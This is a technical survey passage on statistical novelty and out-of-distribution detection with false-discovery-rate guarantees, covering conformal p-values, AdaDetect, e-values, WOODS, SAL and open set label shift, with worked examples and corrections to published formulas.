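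John Storey's widely used estimator of the nominal share divides the fraction of p-values above a cutoff λ by 1−λ, since most large p-values come from hypotheses without an effect. Apart from a small finite-sample correction, one minus this estimate is the lower bound on π from Theorem 6 of the 2010 paper, for the rule that flags p-values up to λ. *Dynamic adaptive procedures that control the false discovery rate* (2017) explains that if P1 is impure, then whatever the cutoff, some real effects may have p-values above it, which tends to make the estimated nominal share too high.

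### A bound for every rule at once

Proposition 12 of Blanchard and colleagues bounds the fraction of false alarms without assuming that P0 is uniform. Let ε_m and ε_n be limits on the sampling error that hold for all rules in the learner's set, and let π̂₋ be the lower bound on π from Theorem 7. With probability at least 1−2δ, every rule satisfies

marginal FDR ≤ (R̂0 + ε_m)(1 − π̂₋) / (1 − R̂X − ε_n)

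and

false discovery proportion ≤ ((R̂0 + ε_m)(1 − π̂₋) + ε_n) / (1 − R̂X),

provided that the denominators are positive. The first bound concerns future cases, and the second concerns the unlabeled batch itself.

With errors of 0.02 in the running example, π̂₋ is 0.19. For the rule that flags cell b, the first bound is 0.32 × 0.81/0.405 = 64% and the second is 66%. The true fraction of false alarms among flagged cases is 53%. Using π̂₋ = 0 would raise the first bound to 79%.

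Neither bound requires irreducibility, because an underestimate of π only makes them more cautious.

Blanchard and colleagues suggest searching for the rule that flags the most unlabeled cases while keeping the bound below the user's target, but they do not analyze this procedure. They describe it as maximizing R̂X, but R̂X is the unflagged share, so this appears to be a slip. The bounds are too crude for a user who wants to flag only a few cases. With errors of 0.02, the first bound is useless for any rule that flags less than 2% of the batch.

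### P-values from ranks

Conformal methods avoid this problem by comparing ranks. Write τ for the target FDR, which most sources call α, and n for the number of unlabeled cases. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use this procedure:

1. Train a score on part of the clean sample, so that high scores mean a case looks novel.
2. Score the other r clean cases, called the reference sample, and all the unlabeled cases.
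3. Give each unlabeled case the p-value (1 + number of reference cases that score at least as high)/(r+1).
4. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most τk/n, and flag the k cases with the smallest p-values.

The last step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995. If an unlabeled case is nominal, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the reference scores, so its p-value is at most t with probability at most t. In a batch of 1,000, we expect at most 10 nominal cases with p-values up to 0.01. If 100 cases have such p-values, at most about 10% of them should be nominal, so the procedure flags them when the target fraction of false alarms is 10%.

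This calculation does not use P1. It also does not need π, the share of novelties in the batch, because it counts false alarms as if the whole batch were nominal. The FDR is at most (1−π)τ. The guarantee holds even with a poor score, but a poor score leads to fewer discoveries.

The proof has to account for all the p-values depending on the same reference sample. If that sample happens to contain few high scores, every p-value is too small. Bates and colleagues prove that the p-values have a form of positive dependence. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR under this form of dependence, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) also explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*.

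Other tests are less robust. Fisher's combination test, for example, merges all the p-values to decide whether the batch contains any novelties. With three times as many unlabeled cases as reference cases, a Fisher test set to give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one about 20% of the time in large samples.

The FDR guarantee is an average over reference samples, but most users have only one. Suppose a user with 100 reference cases flags every case with a p-value up to 0.1. The false positive rate is about 10% on average, but it exceeds 15% for about one reference sample in 18. *Asymptotics for conformal inference* (Gazin, 2024) shows how this variation depends on the sizes of the reference sample and the test batch. In a large batch of nominal cases, the fraction with p-values below a fixed threshold has about twice the variance when the reference sample is the same size as the batch as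 it does when the reference sample is unlimited.

Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for at least a fraction 1−δ of reference samples. The adjustment somewhat reduces power, the ability to detect novelties. With 1,000 reference cases and δ = 0.1, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

The size of the reference sample also limits how small a p-value can be. With 999 reference cases the minimum is 0.001, so for a batch of 1,000 and a target of 10% false alarms among flagged cases, the procedure must flag at least 10 cases or none. To flag just one case, it needs at least 9,999 reference cases.

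### Learning the score from the mixture

A score trained only on clean data cannot adapt to the novelties in the batch, and neither can the inductive method. A classifier trained to separate all the clean cases from the batch can adapt, but the same clean cases cannot then serve as the reference sample. The classifier would memorize its training cases, making nominal cases in the batch score higher than reference cases.

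Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, solve this with a method called AdaDetect. They hide the reference cases among the unlabeled ones during training:

1. Split the clean sample into a training part and a reference part.
2. Pool the reference part with the unlabeled batch.
3. Train a classifier to separate the training part from the pool.
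4. Use its scores to compute p-values from the reference part, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

The essential condition is that reordering the pool must not change the score function. The classifier is then given no information about which pool cases are clean. If it memorizes the pool, it raises the scores of both reference cases and nominal unlabeled cases, so their ranks stay comparable.

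The clean cases and the nominal unlabeled cases must also be exchangeable given the novelties, meaning that swapping them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from P0 satisfy this condition, and each novelty may have a different distribution. If no two scores are equal, AdaDetect then keeps the FDR at or below (1−π)τ with any classifier.

The hidden reference cases dilute the novelties. If there are as many hidden cases as batch cases, the proportion of novelties in the pool is half that in the batch. An ideal classifier would still rank the cases in the same order, but the task is harder for a real one.

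Marandon and colleagues tested AdaDetect on real data with 5,000 clean cases, 1,000 unlabeled cases, π = 0.1 and a target FDR of 10%. They used 1,000 of the clean cases as the reference part. The table shows the average detection rate over 100 runs. The isolation forest learned from clean data only, and the other three classifiers used AdaDetect.

| Dataset | Isolation forest | Random forest | Neural network | Support vector machine |
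|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 45% | 99% | 76% | 85% |
| Credit card | 39% | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| KDDCup99 | 56% | 99% | 52% | 66% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% | 47% | 43% |
| Musk | 0% | 4% | 11% | 40% |
| MNIST (4s and 9s) | 0% | 3% | 1% | 52% |

The average false discovery proportion was at most 10% in every cell of the table, whether the random forest found nearly all the novelties, as on Shuttle, or almost none, as on Musk. On MNIST, using a convolutional network, which suits images, raised AdaDetect's detection rate to 93%. A convolutional network trained only on clean images found 3% of the novelties.

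The guarantee also holds when the target is unattainable. With a target of 10% in the running example, the FDR is at most 7.5% on average over batches. Any non-empty list of flagged insects is at least 53% nominal in expectation, so the procedure can flag insects in at most about 14% of batches. A user who needs to catch a particular fraction of novelties has to control the detection rate separately.

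### What an estimate of the novelty share adds

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is conservative because it sets its threshold as if the whole batch were nominal. A user who knew π could run it at level τ/(1−π) and still keep the FDR at or below τ. For τ = 10%, this level is 13.3% when π = 0.25 but only 10.1% when π = 0.01.

The gain can be large when the target is near the lowest achievable value. Suppose the target in the running example is 60%, an impractical figure chosen for illustration, and the samples are very large. The plain procedure estimates the fraction of false alarms in cell b as 0.3/0.425 = 71%, so it flags nothing. Given π = 0.25, the procedure instead estimates 53% for cell b and 55% for b and c together, so it flags both cells, which contain all the novelties, and some of cell a.

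In practice, the user has to estimate the nominal share. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values with Storey's estimator keep the FDR at or below τ if the user fixes a suitable cutoff in advance. Marandon and colleagues prove the same for AdaDetect, both with Storey's estimator and with one based on a quantile of the p-values. These proofs do not cover estimates from other methods, such as best bin estimation.

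If P1 is reducible, the guarantee still holds, but the procedure flags fewer cases than it could.

### Using the whole clean sample

Splitting the clean sample leaves less data for training and for reference, and a different random split can produce a different list of discoveries. Lee, Popov and Ren (2026), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, use all the clean cases for both purposes. (They are a different group from the Lee and colleagues who studied unlabeled cases from the wrong population.)

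The method replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 for a nominal case and should be large for a novelty. The procedure finds the largest k for which the k largest e-values are all at least n/(τk), and flags those k cases. Each nominal case among them adds 1/k to the false discovery proportion, and 1/k is at most τ/n times its e-value. The FDR is therefore at most τ/n times the sum of the nominal cases' average e-values, which is at most (1−π)τ. This bound holds however the e-values depend on one another.

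To compute the e-values, the method picks a score threshold from the data. Cases below the threshold get an e-value of zero. With m clean cases, the others get

(m+1) / (1 + number of clean cases at or above the threshold).

With 150 clean cases, two of them above the threshold, this is 151/3, or about 50. In a batch of 50 with a target of 10%, the procedure flags the cases above the threshold if there are at least ten of them.

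The simplest version trains one outlier detector on all the data, without using information about which sample each case came from. Another version trains a separate score for each unlabeled case and can choose the most promising model for that case. Lee and colleagues give an example in which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure exceeds its FDR target when applied to p-values from the second version. The e-values remain valid, and a further step increases their power without weakening the guarantee.

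In simulations with 150 clean cases, 50 features and a target of 10% false alarms among flagged cases, the simplest version (or a variant that leaves out each case when scoring it) found more novelties than split-sample conformal methods at every signal strength. AdaDetect did worst, but its earlier results used 5,000 clean cases, so the two findings do not conflict. The smallest batches contained only about ten novelties, too few to learn from. The novelties were also spread more widely than the nominal cases around the same centers, which favors methods that flag whatever is rare.

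Lee and colleagues also tested the version with model selection on prompts written for language models, using 2,000 benign prompts as the clean sample and batches of 100 prompts that each included 20 malicious ones. It generally found more of the malicious prompts than split-sample methods did, even when those methods used the model that was best in hindsight.

### Cases that are unusual only in context

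Some cases are novel only in relation to other information. Several hundred bicycle rentals in an hour may be normal at 8:00 but not at 3:00. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for such cases by giving more weight to data from similar contexts.

This weighting leaves few clean cases for each comparison, so their method also uses the unlabeled batch, giving less weight to cases that look novel according to an estimated density ratio. A final ranking against the clean reference cases makes the p-values valid even if that estimate is poor. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure alone no longer guarantees FDR control, so the method adds a randomized correction. The FDR then stays at or below the target if the contexts have the same distribution in both samples.

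The figures below are average detection rates on two datasets with a target false discovery rate (FDR) of 20%, with the average false discovery proportion in parentheses. One score measures a case's distance from a predicted value, and the other measures its distance from a predicted range.

| Data and score | Standard conformal | Localized, clean data only | Localized, with unlabeled data |
|---|---|---|---|
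| House prices, value | 56.5% (15.0%) | 61.5% (16.8%) | 79.2% (15.2%) |
| House prices, range | 52.9% (13.3%) | 52.0% (15.3%) | 64.2% (14.0%) |
| Bike rentals, value | 25.8% (14.5%) | 39.3% (23.8%) | 57.3% (15.8%) |
| Bike rentals, range | 38.3% (14.9%) | 38.8% (20.9%) | 50.2% (16.5%) |

The new method found the most novelties in all four comparisons. The older localized method exceeded the target on the bike data, which Wu and colleagues attribute to dependence between observations over time. Neither dataset had natural novelties. The researchers added artificial ones to the bike data. In the house-price data, they defined novelties as the sales that a prediction model fitted worst, which makes these novelties easier for this kind of score to find.

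### When nominal cases differ between the samples

All these guarantees fail if nominal cases in the batch look different from the clean ones. Suppose a batch contains no novelties, but 2% of its images are badly blurred, compared with 0.1% of the reference images. If blurred images get the highest scores, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure estimates that only 5% of the alarms would be false if it flagged them (0.1/2). With a target of 10% and enough data, it flags the blurred images, and all of these alarms are false because the batch contains no novelties.

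Lee and colleagues restore control by weighting the clean cases, but the user has to know how the density of nominal cases differs between the batch and the clean sample. The user may know this if the difference comes from a known selection process, such as collecting clean prompts only from certain groups of people. Gazin shows that wrong weights can move a conformal method's error rate away from its target even with unlimited data. The user cannot estimate the weights by comparing the two samples, because novelties in the batch also change its density.

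## Do the guarantees carry over to deep networks trained on deployment data?

The argument for learning from a mixture still applies to deep networks, but the known numerical bounds are almost uninformative for a network with millions of weights, so the case for these methods rests on experiments. Both the theory and most of the experiments assume that nominal cases have the same distribution in deployment as in training.

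### Deployment data as a mixture

A classifier in use receives a stream of unlabeled inputs, most of which belong to the classes it was trained on. Recognizing the inputs that don't is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) calls this stream "wild data" and describes it with the contamination model, using the labeled training data as the clean sample.

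Earlier detectors often trained on a separate collection of outliers. Someone has to remove nominal cases from such a collection, and its outliers may not resemble the novelties that appear later. Wild data take almost no effort to collect and contain the novelties that appear in deployment.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues set aside the case π = 0 as straightforward, but a user who does not know that π is zero could train a detector that learns only noise.

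### WOODS: a limit on false positives as a training constraint

Their method, WOODS, trains one network both to classify known cases and to flag novelties. It looks for the weights that flag as many wild cases as possible while meeting two constraints:

- The network flags at most a fraction α of clean cases.
- Its classification loss stays below a limit, which the experiments set at twice the loss of the original classifier.

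Without the second constraint, this is the procedure of Blanchard and colleagues.

The network flags a case according to its energy, E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_j(x)), where f_j(x) is the network's output for class j. The energy is low when at least one output is high, and WOODS flags cases with energy above zero. For a smooth loss, WOODS uses the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1+e^(−t)). A clean case costs σ(wE) and a wild case costs σ(−wE), where w is a slope that the network learns. (The printed formula has the opposite signs, which works only if w is negative.)

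The two losses add up to 1 for every case, so the algebra behind Theorem 1 of Blanchard and colleagues still holds when average losses replace error rates. Proposition 3.1 of the WOODS paper therefore gives a similar bound. With high probability, the average loss on novelties exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most a constant times (ε_m + ε_n)/π, where m is the number of clean cases and n the number of wild ones. As before, the learner does not need to know π, and irreducibility does not have to hold.

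The average loss can be lower than the false positive rate, however, because a flagged clean case can have a loss as low as ½. An average loss of α therefore allows a false positive rate of up to 2α. Users can avoid this by resetting the threshold on clean cases held back from training.

The more serious difficulty is that ε_m and ε_n include the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the candidate networks can fit random labels. A large network can fit them perfectly, so this quantity does not shrink as the samples grow, and the bound gives no useful guarantee. Katz-Samuels and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that penalties on large weights, the classification task and a small learning rate keep the network from using its full flexibility. Their argument is plausible but does not supply a bound.

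### What WOODS achieved in 2022

The main tests used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Half of the 50,000 training images formed the clean sample, and the other half supplied the nominal part of the wild data. The table gives the percentage of novelties missed (called "FPR95" in the OOD literature) at a false positive rate of 5%, with π = 0.1. The Mahalanobis method, which measures the distance from known classes, had the lowest average miss rate of the clean-data methods in this comparison. In the last column, the wild novelties were random images from the internet instead of the kind used in the test.

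| Test novelties | Mahalanobis, clean data only | WOODS, same novelties in the mixture | WOODS, other novelties in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 57.5 | 0.5 | 71.7 |
| Scenes, resized | 21.2 | 0.4 | 59.3 |
| Scenes, cropped | 91.2 | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| Textures | 39.4 | 17.9 | 61.4 |
| Places | 88.8 | 37.9 | 64.2 |
| Average | 59.6 | 11.5 | 54.3 |

WOODS missed far fewer novelties when the mixture contained the same kind as the test data, but it did worse than the Mahalanobis method on three of the five datasets when the mixture contained other kinds. The theory predicts success only when later novelties come from the same P1 as those in the mixture, and performance in these experiments depended heavily on that condition.

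Rare novelties were harder to learn from, consistent with the factor 1/π. When random images served as the novelties in both the wild and the test data, WOODS missed 62% of the test novelties at π = 0.05, 50% at π = 0.2 and 45% at π = 0.5. The results are somewhat optimistic, because Katz-Samuels and colleagues used known novelties as validation data, which a real user would not have.

### SAL: filter first, then classify

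Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, first pick out likely novelties from the wild data and then train on them. Their method, SAL ("separate and learn"), uses gradients. The gradient of a case's loss lists how the loss would change with each weight of the network, and it tends to be small for cases that the network handles confidently. The procedure is:

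1. Train a classifier on the clean sample.
2. Compute the gradient for each wild case, using the predicted label in place of the unknown true one. Subtract the average gradient of the clean sample.
3. Find the direction along which these differences are largest overall, measured by the sum of squares. This is the top singular vector of the matrix of differences.
4. Score each wild case by the square of its component in that direction.
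5. Keep the cases that score above a threshold T as candidate outliers. T can be set so that, for example, 95% of clean cases score below it.
6. Train a detector to separate the clean sample from the candidates.

The separability theorem concerns the first five steps. Besides independent draws from the contamination model, it assumes the following:

- The weights of both networks stay within a ball of fixed radius.
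- Both losses are nonnegative and smooth, so a gradient changes by at most β times the change in the weights. At the center of the ball, losses and gradients are bounded over all inputs.
- Using the predicted label never gives a higher loss than using any other label.
- P0 and PX differ in their gradients. Let R* be the lowest average loss that any classifier in the set achieves on nominal cases. For every classifier whose loss is at most some γ > R*, the average gradients under P0 and PX, computed with predicted labels, are more than ζ apart.
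- This gap is large enough. For some η between 0 and 1, the quantity Δ = (1−η)²ζ² − 8βR* is positive.
- The clean sample has on the order of d/min{η²Δ, (γ−R*)²} cases and the wild sample d/(η²ζ²), where d is the number of weights.
- T is below 0.9M, where M is an upper limit on the score.

Then, with probability at least 0.9, the fraction of nominal wild cases that become candidates is at most

8βR*/T + O(√(d/m)/T) + O(√(d/((1−π)n))/T).

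The fraction of novelties that the filter misses is at most

B + O(√(d/m)/π) + O(√(max{d, D²/π²}/(π²(1−π)n))),

where D = 0.98η²ζ² − 8βR* and B = max{0, 1 − D/π}/(1 − T/M).

The printed formula for B appears to be missing a division by M. The proof shows that novelties score at least D/π on average, apart from sampling error, and that no score exceeds M, so at most a fraction (1 − D/(πM))/(1 − T/M) of novelties can score T or less. Without the division by M, the formula depends on the units of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies D by 100, although the filter would still select the same cases.

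Du and colleagues conclude that B is zero once ζ is at least 2.011√(8βR*) + 1.011√π, and they report that CIFAR-100 easily satisfies this condition. With the correction, however, B is zero only if nearly every novelty has the highest possible score. If half the novelties have the same distribution as nominal cases, the filter will miss most of that half even when ζ is large. In the experiments with textures as novelties, the filter missed 20% to 37% of them.

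The learnability theorem concerns the detector trained in step 6. Its risk is the average loss on nominal cases plus the average loss on novelties. The theorem also requires a clean sample on the order of d/min{π, D}², a wild sample on the order of (d + D)/(π²(1−π)min{π, D}²), and T below 0.9M · min{1, D/π}. With probability at least 0.89, the risk then exceeds the lowest achievable risk by at most

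3.5L·B/(1−B) + 9(1−π)LβR*/(π(1−B)T),

plus sampling error, where L is an upper limit on the detector's loss. This theorem uses the same B, so it needs the same correction.

The factor (1−π)/π accounts for the nominal cases among the candidates. For example, if the filter selects every novelty and 5% of nominal cases, nominal cases make up 31% of the candidates when π = 0.1 and 83% when π = 0.01.

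The sampling terms are too large to be informative here. With a million weights and 25,000 clean images, √(d/m) is 6.3 before constants, and an error rate cannot exceed 1.

### How SAL's conditions compare with irreducibility

The average gradient under PX differs from the one under P0 by π times the difference between the average gradients of novelties and nominal cases. The gap ζ therefore depends on both how common novelties are and how different their average gradient is. Irreducibility, by contrast, concerns only the region where novelties are rarest relative to nominal cases.

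Neither condition implies the other. If a fifth of P1 actually comes from P0, the difference between their average gradients shrinks by a fifth, which may still leave a large gap. But the two samples no longer determine π. An irreducible P1 may also have the same average gradient as P0. SAL's theorem then does not apply, although an ideal classifier could still rank the cases correctly.

| Aim | Must the user know π? | What must hold for P0 and P1? |
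|---|---|---|
| Best detector at a fixed false positive rate | No | They differ, and π > 0 |
| SAL's filter and detector | No, but the bounds depend on π | Their average gradients differ enough |
| Estimate of π from the two samples | – | P1 is irreducible, or a substitute assumption holds |
| Detection rate without labeled novelties | Yes, or a reliable estimate | Irreducibility, if the estimate relies on it |

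WOODS and SAL do not address the last two aims. Their published detection rates were measured on test sets with labeled novelties, so a user who trains the same network on unlabeled deployment data would not know the network's detection rate.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

On the CIFAR-100 tests with π = 0.1, SAL missed 1.9% of novelties on average. A variant of WOODS with a separate output for detection missed 7.8%, and the best method that used only clean data missed 42.8%. SAL needed the predicted labels, because replacing them with random ones raised its average miss rate to 57.4%.

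Novelties that resemble nominal cases were harder to detect. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as nominal and CIFAR-100 images as novelties, SAL missed 24.5% of the novelties and WOODS missed 38.9%. These results come from small images and artificial mixtures.

Later work has kept the contamination model and changed the filter. *LoD* (2025) deliberately assigns noisy labels to the wild data and uses differences in loss to find novelties. *Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) uses the median of the wild gradients, taken separately for each weight. Its algorithm repeatedly drops the cases whose removal brings this median closest to the average gradient of the clean sample. Abbas, Falahati and colleagues report that the share of novelties missed was 1.3 percentage points lower than with WOODS on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 points lower on CIFAR-10.

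The guarantee for Medix provides little information about the filter. It covers an ideal version that keeps exactly as many cases as there are nominal ones, and it limits the fraction of nominal cases discarded to π/(1−π) plus sampling error. Any selection of that size satisfies this limit, because it discards only as many cases as there are novelties. For π = 0.1, the limit is 11%, and a random selection would discard only 10% of nominal cases.

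Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tested WOODS on photographs of apple leaves with 8,527 labeled training images. The unlabeled mixture contained 1,505 leaves and 1,600 unrelated images, so about 52% of it was novel. WOODS reached AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.87 on cars, textures and flowers, none of which came from the mixture's outlier set. A method that received the same 1,600 images as labeled outliers reached 0.94 to 0.95, so labels still helped even at this high novelty share.

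Training was also unstable. WOODS multiplies the penalty on a constraint whenever the network violates it by more than a tolerance. In Shah's first runs, one penalty weight grew past 20, and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Stable training required a smaller step size for the constraints, a cap on the penalty and a higher α, 0.1 instead of 0.05. Raising α is a real drawback because it relaxes the user's intended limit on false positives.

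*Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) applies a similar two-stage approach beyond images, to text from language models, where the unlabeled mixture contains truthful and hallucinated answers.

### Learning without a mixture sample

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study a learner that has only clean data and must do well for every pair of P0 and P1 in some known family. A problem is *uniformly* learnable if a single sample size, fixed in advance by ε and δ, is enough for the whole family. It is *non-uniformly* learnable if the learner can always eventually stop and return a good rule, but the amount of data it will need can't be known in advance.

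| What the learner knows | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| P0 and P1 have disjoint supports | No | No |
| The supports are more than a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the nominal region has a known maximum diameter |
| Disjoint supports, and P0 or P1 has a density of known smoothness (Hölder continuity) | Yes | Yes, with the same limit on diameter |
| Disjoint supports and a convex nominal region, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
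| The same, and P0 has a density | Yes | No |

The positive results use simple algorithms. If novelties are always more than a distance r from the nominal region, the learner can draw a ball of radius r around each clean case and flag everything outside the balls. If the nominal region is convex and P0 has a density, the learner can flag everything outside the convex hull of the clean sample.

Disjoint supports are not enough to guarantee low error, even for very simple rules. Garov and Chaudhuri prove this for a set of rules of VC dimension 1, each of which flags a single point. No learner can guarantee an expected error below π(1−π) across all distributions with disjoint supports. For π = 0.1, this bound is 9%, while flagging nothing gives an error of 10%.

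A mixture sample gives evidence of where novelties lie, which would otherwise have to be assumed. Suppose that all novelties have the same measurement x, which nominal cases never have. Clean data alone may not reveal x, but in a wild sample of 1,000 cases with π = 0.1, about 100 cases have that value. The guarantee of Blanchard and colleagues also allows P0 and P1 to overlap, and it gives a sample size in advance for any set of rules with finite VC dimension and any known lower limit on π. However, it covers only the kinds of novelty present in the mixture, whereas a clean-data guarantee covers every P1 in its family.

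### When nominal cases change in deployment

Seasons, cameras and users change during deployment, and under the contamination model every resulting difference in nominal cases counts as novelty. Even a change in the proportions of known classes is enough to cause large errors.

Suppose a clean sample contains 90% insects of species A and 10% of species B. In the field, 5% of the catch belongs to a new species, C, and the rest is 60% A and 40% B. A camera distinguishes all three species perfectly.

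| Species | Clean sample | Field batch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.38 | 3.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.05 | infinite |

The lowest ratio is 0.63, so the estimated novelty share is 37% instead of the true 5%. The best detector for these samples at α = 5% flags C and half of B. That half of B makes up 5% of the clean sample but 19% of the field batch. The false positive rate in the field is therefore 20%, four times the limit, and 79% of the alarms are false. More data would not reduce these errors.

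Changes in appearance cause the same problem. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) adapts WOODS to wild data in which some known cases look different from the training data. It requires clean cases to have energies below a margin η instead of below zero. If η is negative, a known case can look somewhat unusual and still have an energy below zero. In an example with handwritten digits, accuracy on altered ones rose from 88.1% with WOODS to 96.5%. The margin helps if altered known cases raise the energy less than novelties do, but one cannot verify this from unlabeled data.

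### Open set label shift

If only the proportions of known classes change, we can correct for the change using labels in the clean sample. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) studies this problem. The clean sample has k labeled classes, each with the same distribution in both samples. Their proportions may change in any way, and one new class may appear in the unlabeled sample. With k = 1, this is ordinary PU learning.

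For the proportions to be identifiable, there must be a region where the new class never occurs and where no known class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others. This condition, *weak positivity*, is necessary but not sufficient. An example with two known species and four cells shows why:

| Cell | Species A | Species B | Batch | Left over if A is 50% and B is 30% | Left over if A is 30% and B is 50% |
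|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Both explanations fit the batch and satisfy weak positivity, one in cells 1 and 2 and the other in cells 2 and 3, so the learner cannot determine which species is more common.

Garg and colleagues prove that either of two stronger conditions is sufficient. Under *strong positivity*, each known class has an anchor set, a region where only that class occurs. Under *separability*, the new class never occurs where known classes do, and the known classes' distributions are linearly independent.

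Strong positivity reduces the problem to k PU problems, one for each known class. The novelty share is then whatever remains after subtracting the estimated shares of the known classes, as in Sanderson and Scott's method, and the errors in those estimates add up in the same way.

Garg and colleagues' method, PULSE, uses these estimates only for the relative proportions of the known classes. It resamples the clean data to match those proportions and then solves a single PU problem, alternating best bin estimation with training. In the example with species A, B and C, suppose the estimated shares of A and B are each two percentage points too high, at 59% and 40%. Subtracting both from 100% leaves a novelty share of 1%. PULSE would instead resample the clean data to 59.6% A and 40.4% B. If all later estimates were exact, the lowest ratio would give a novelty share of about 6%, much closer to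 the true 5%.

The tests covered seven datasets of images, text, cells and medical photographs, with some classes held out as the new class. The table gives accuracy over all classes and the absolute error in the novelty share. "No correction" means training a classifier to separate the two samples as if the known classes had kept their proportions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, error in share | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, error in share |
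|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 47.4% | 0.331 | 45.8% | 0.046 |
| k separate PU problems | 83.6% | 0.036 | 36.3% | 0.298 |
| PULSE | 86.1% | 0.008 | 63.4% | 0.078 |

PULSE had the highest accuracy on all seven datasets, but the uncorrected method estimated the share more closely on CIFAR-100. The k separate classifiers recognized 99% of novelties on CIFAR-100 but only 23% of known cases, because a case counts as novel whenever all of them reject it.

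Novelties made up between 22% and 64% of the unlabeled data in these main tests, far more than a typical deployment would contain. The error bound for the estimated proportions also grows quickly with the number of known classes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, keeping the same bound when going from 10 classes to 50 requires 125 times as much labeled data. The guarantee depends on the classifier having a nearly pure bin for each known class.

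PULSE corrects only the proportions. If blur also changes how species A looks in the field, resampling the clean images cannot reproduce that change, and the blurred insects still count toward the novelty share.
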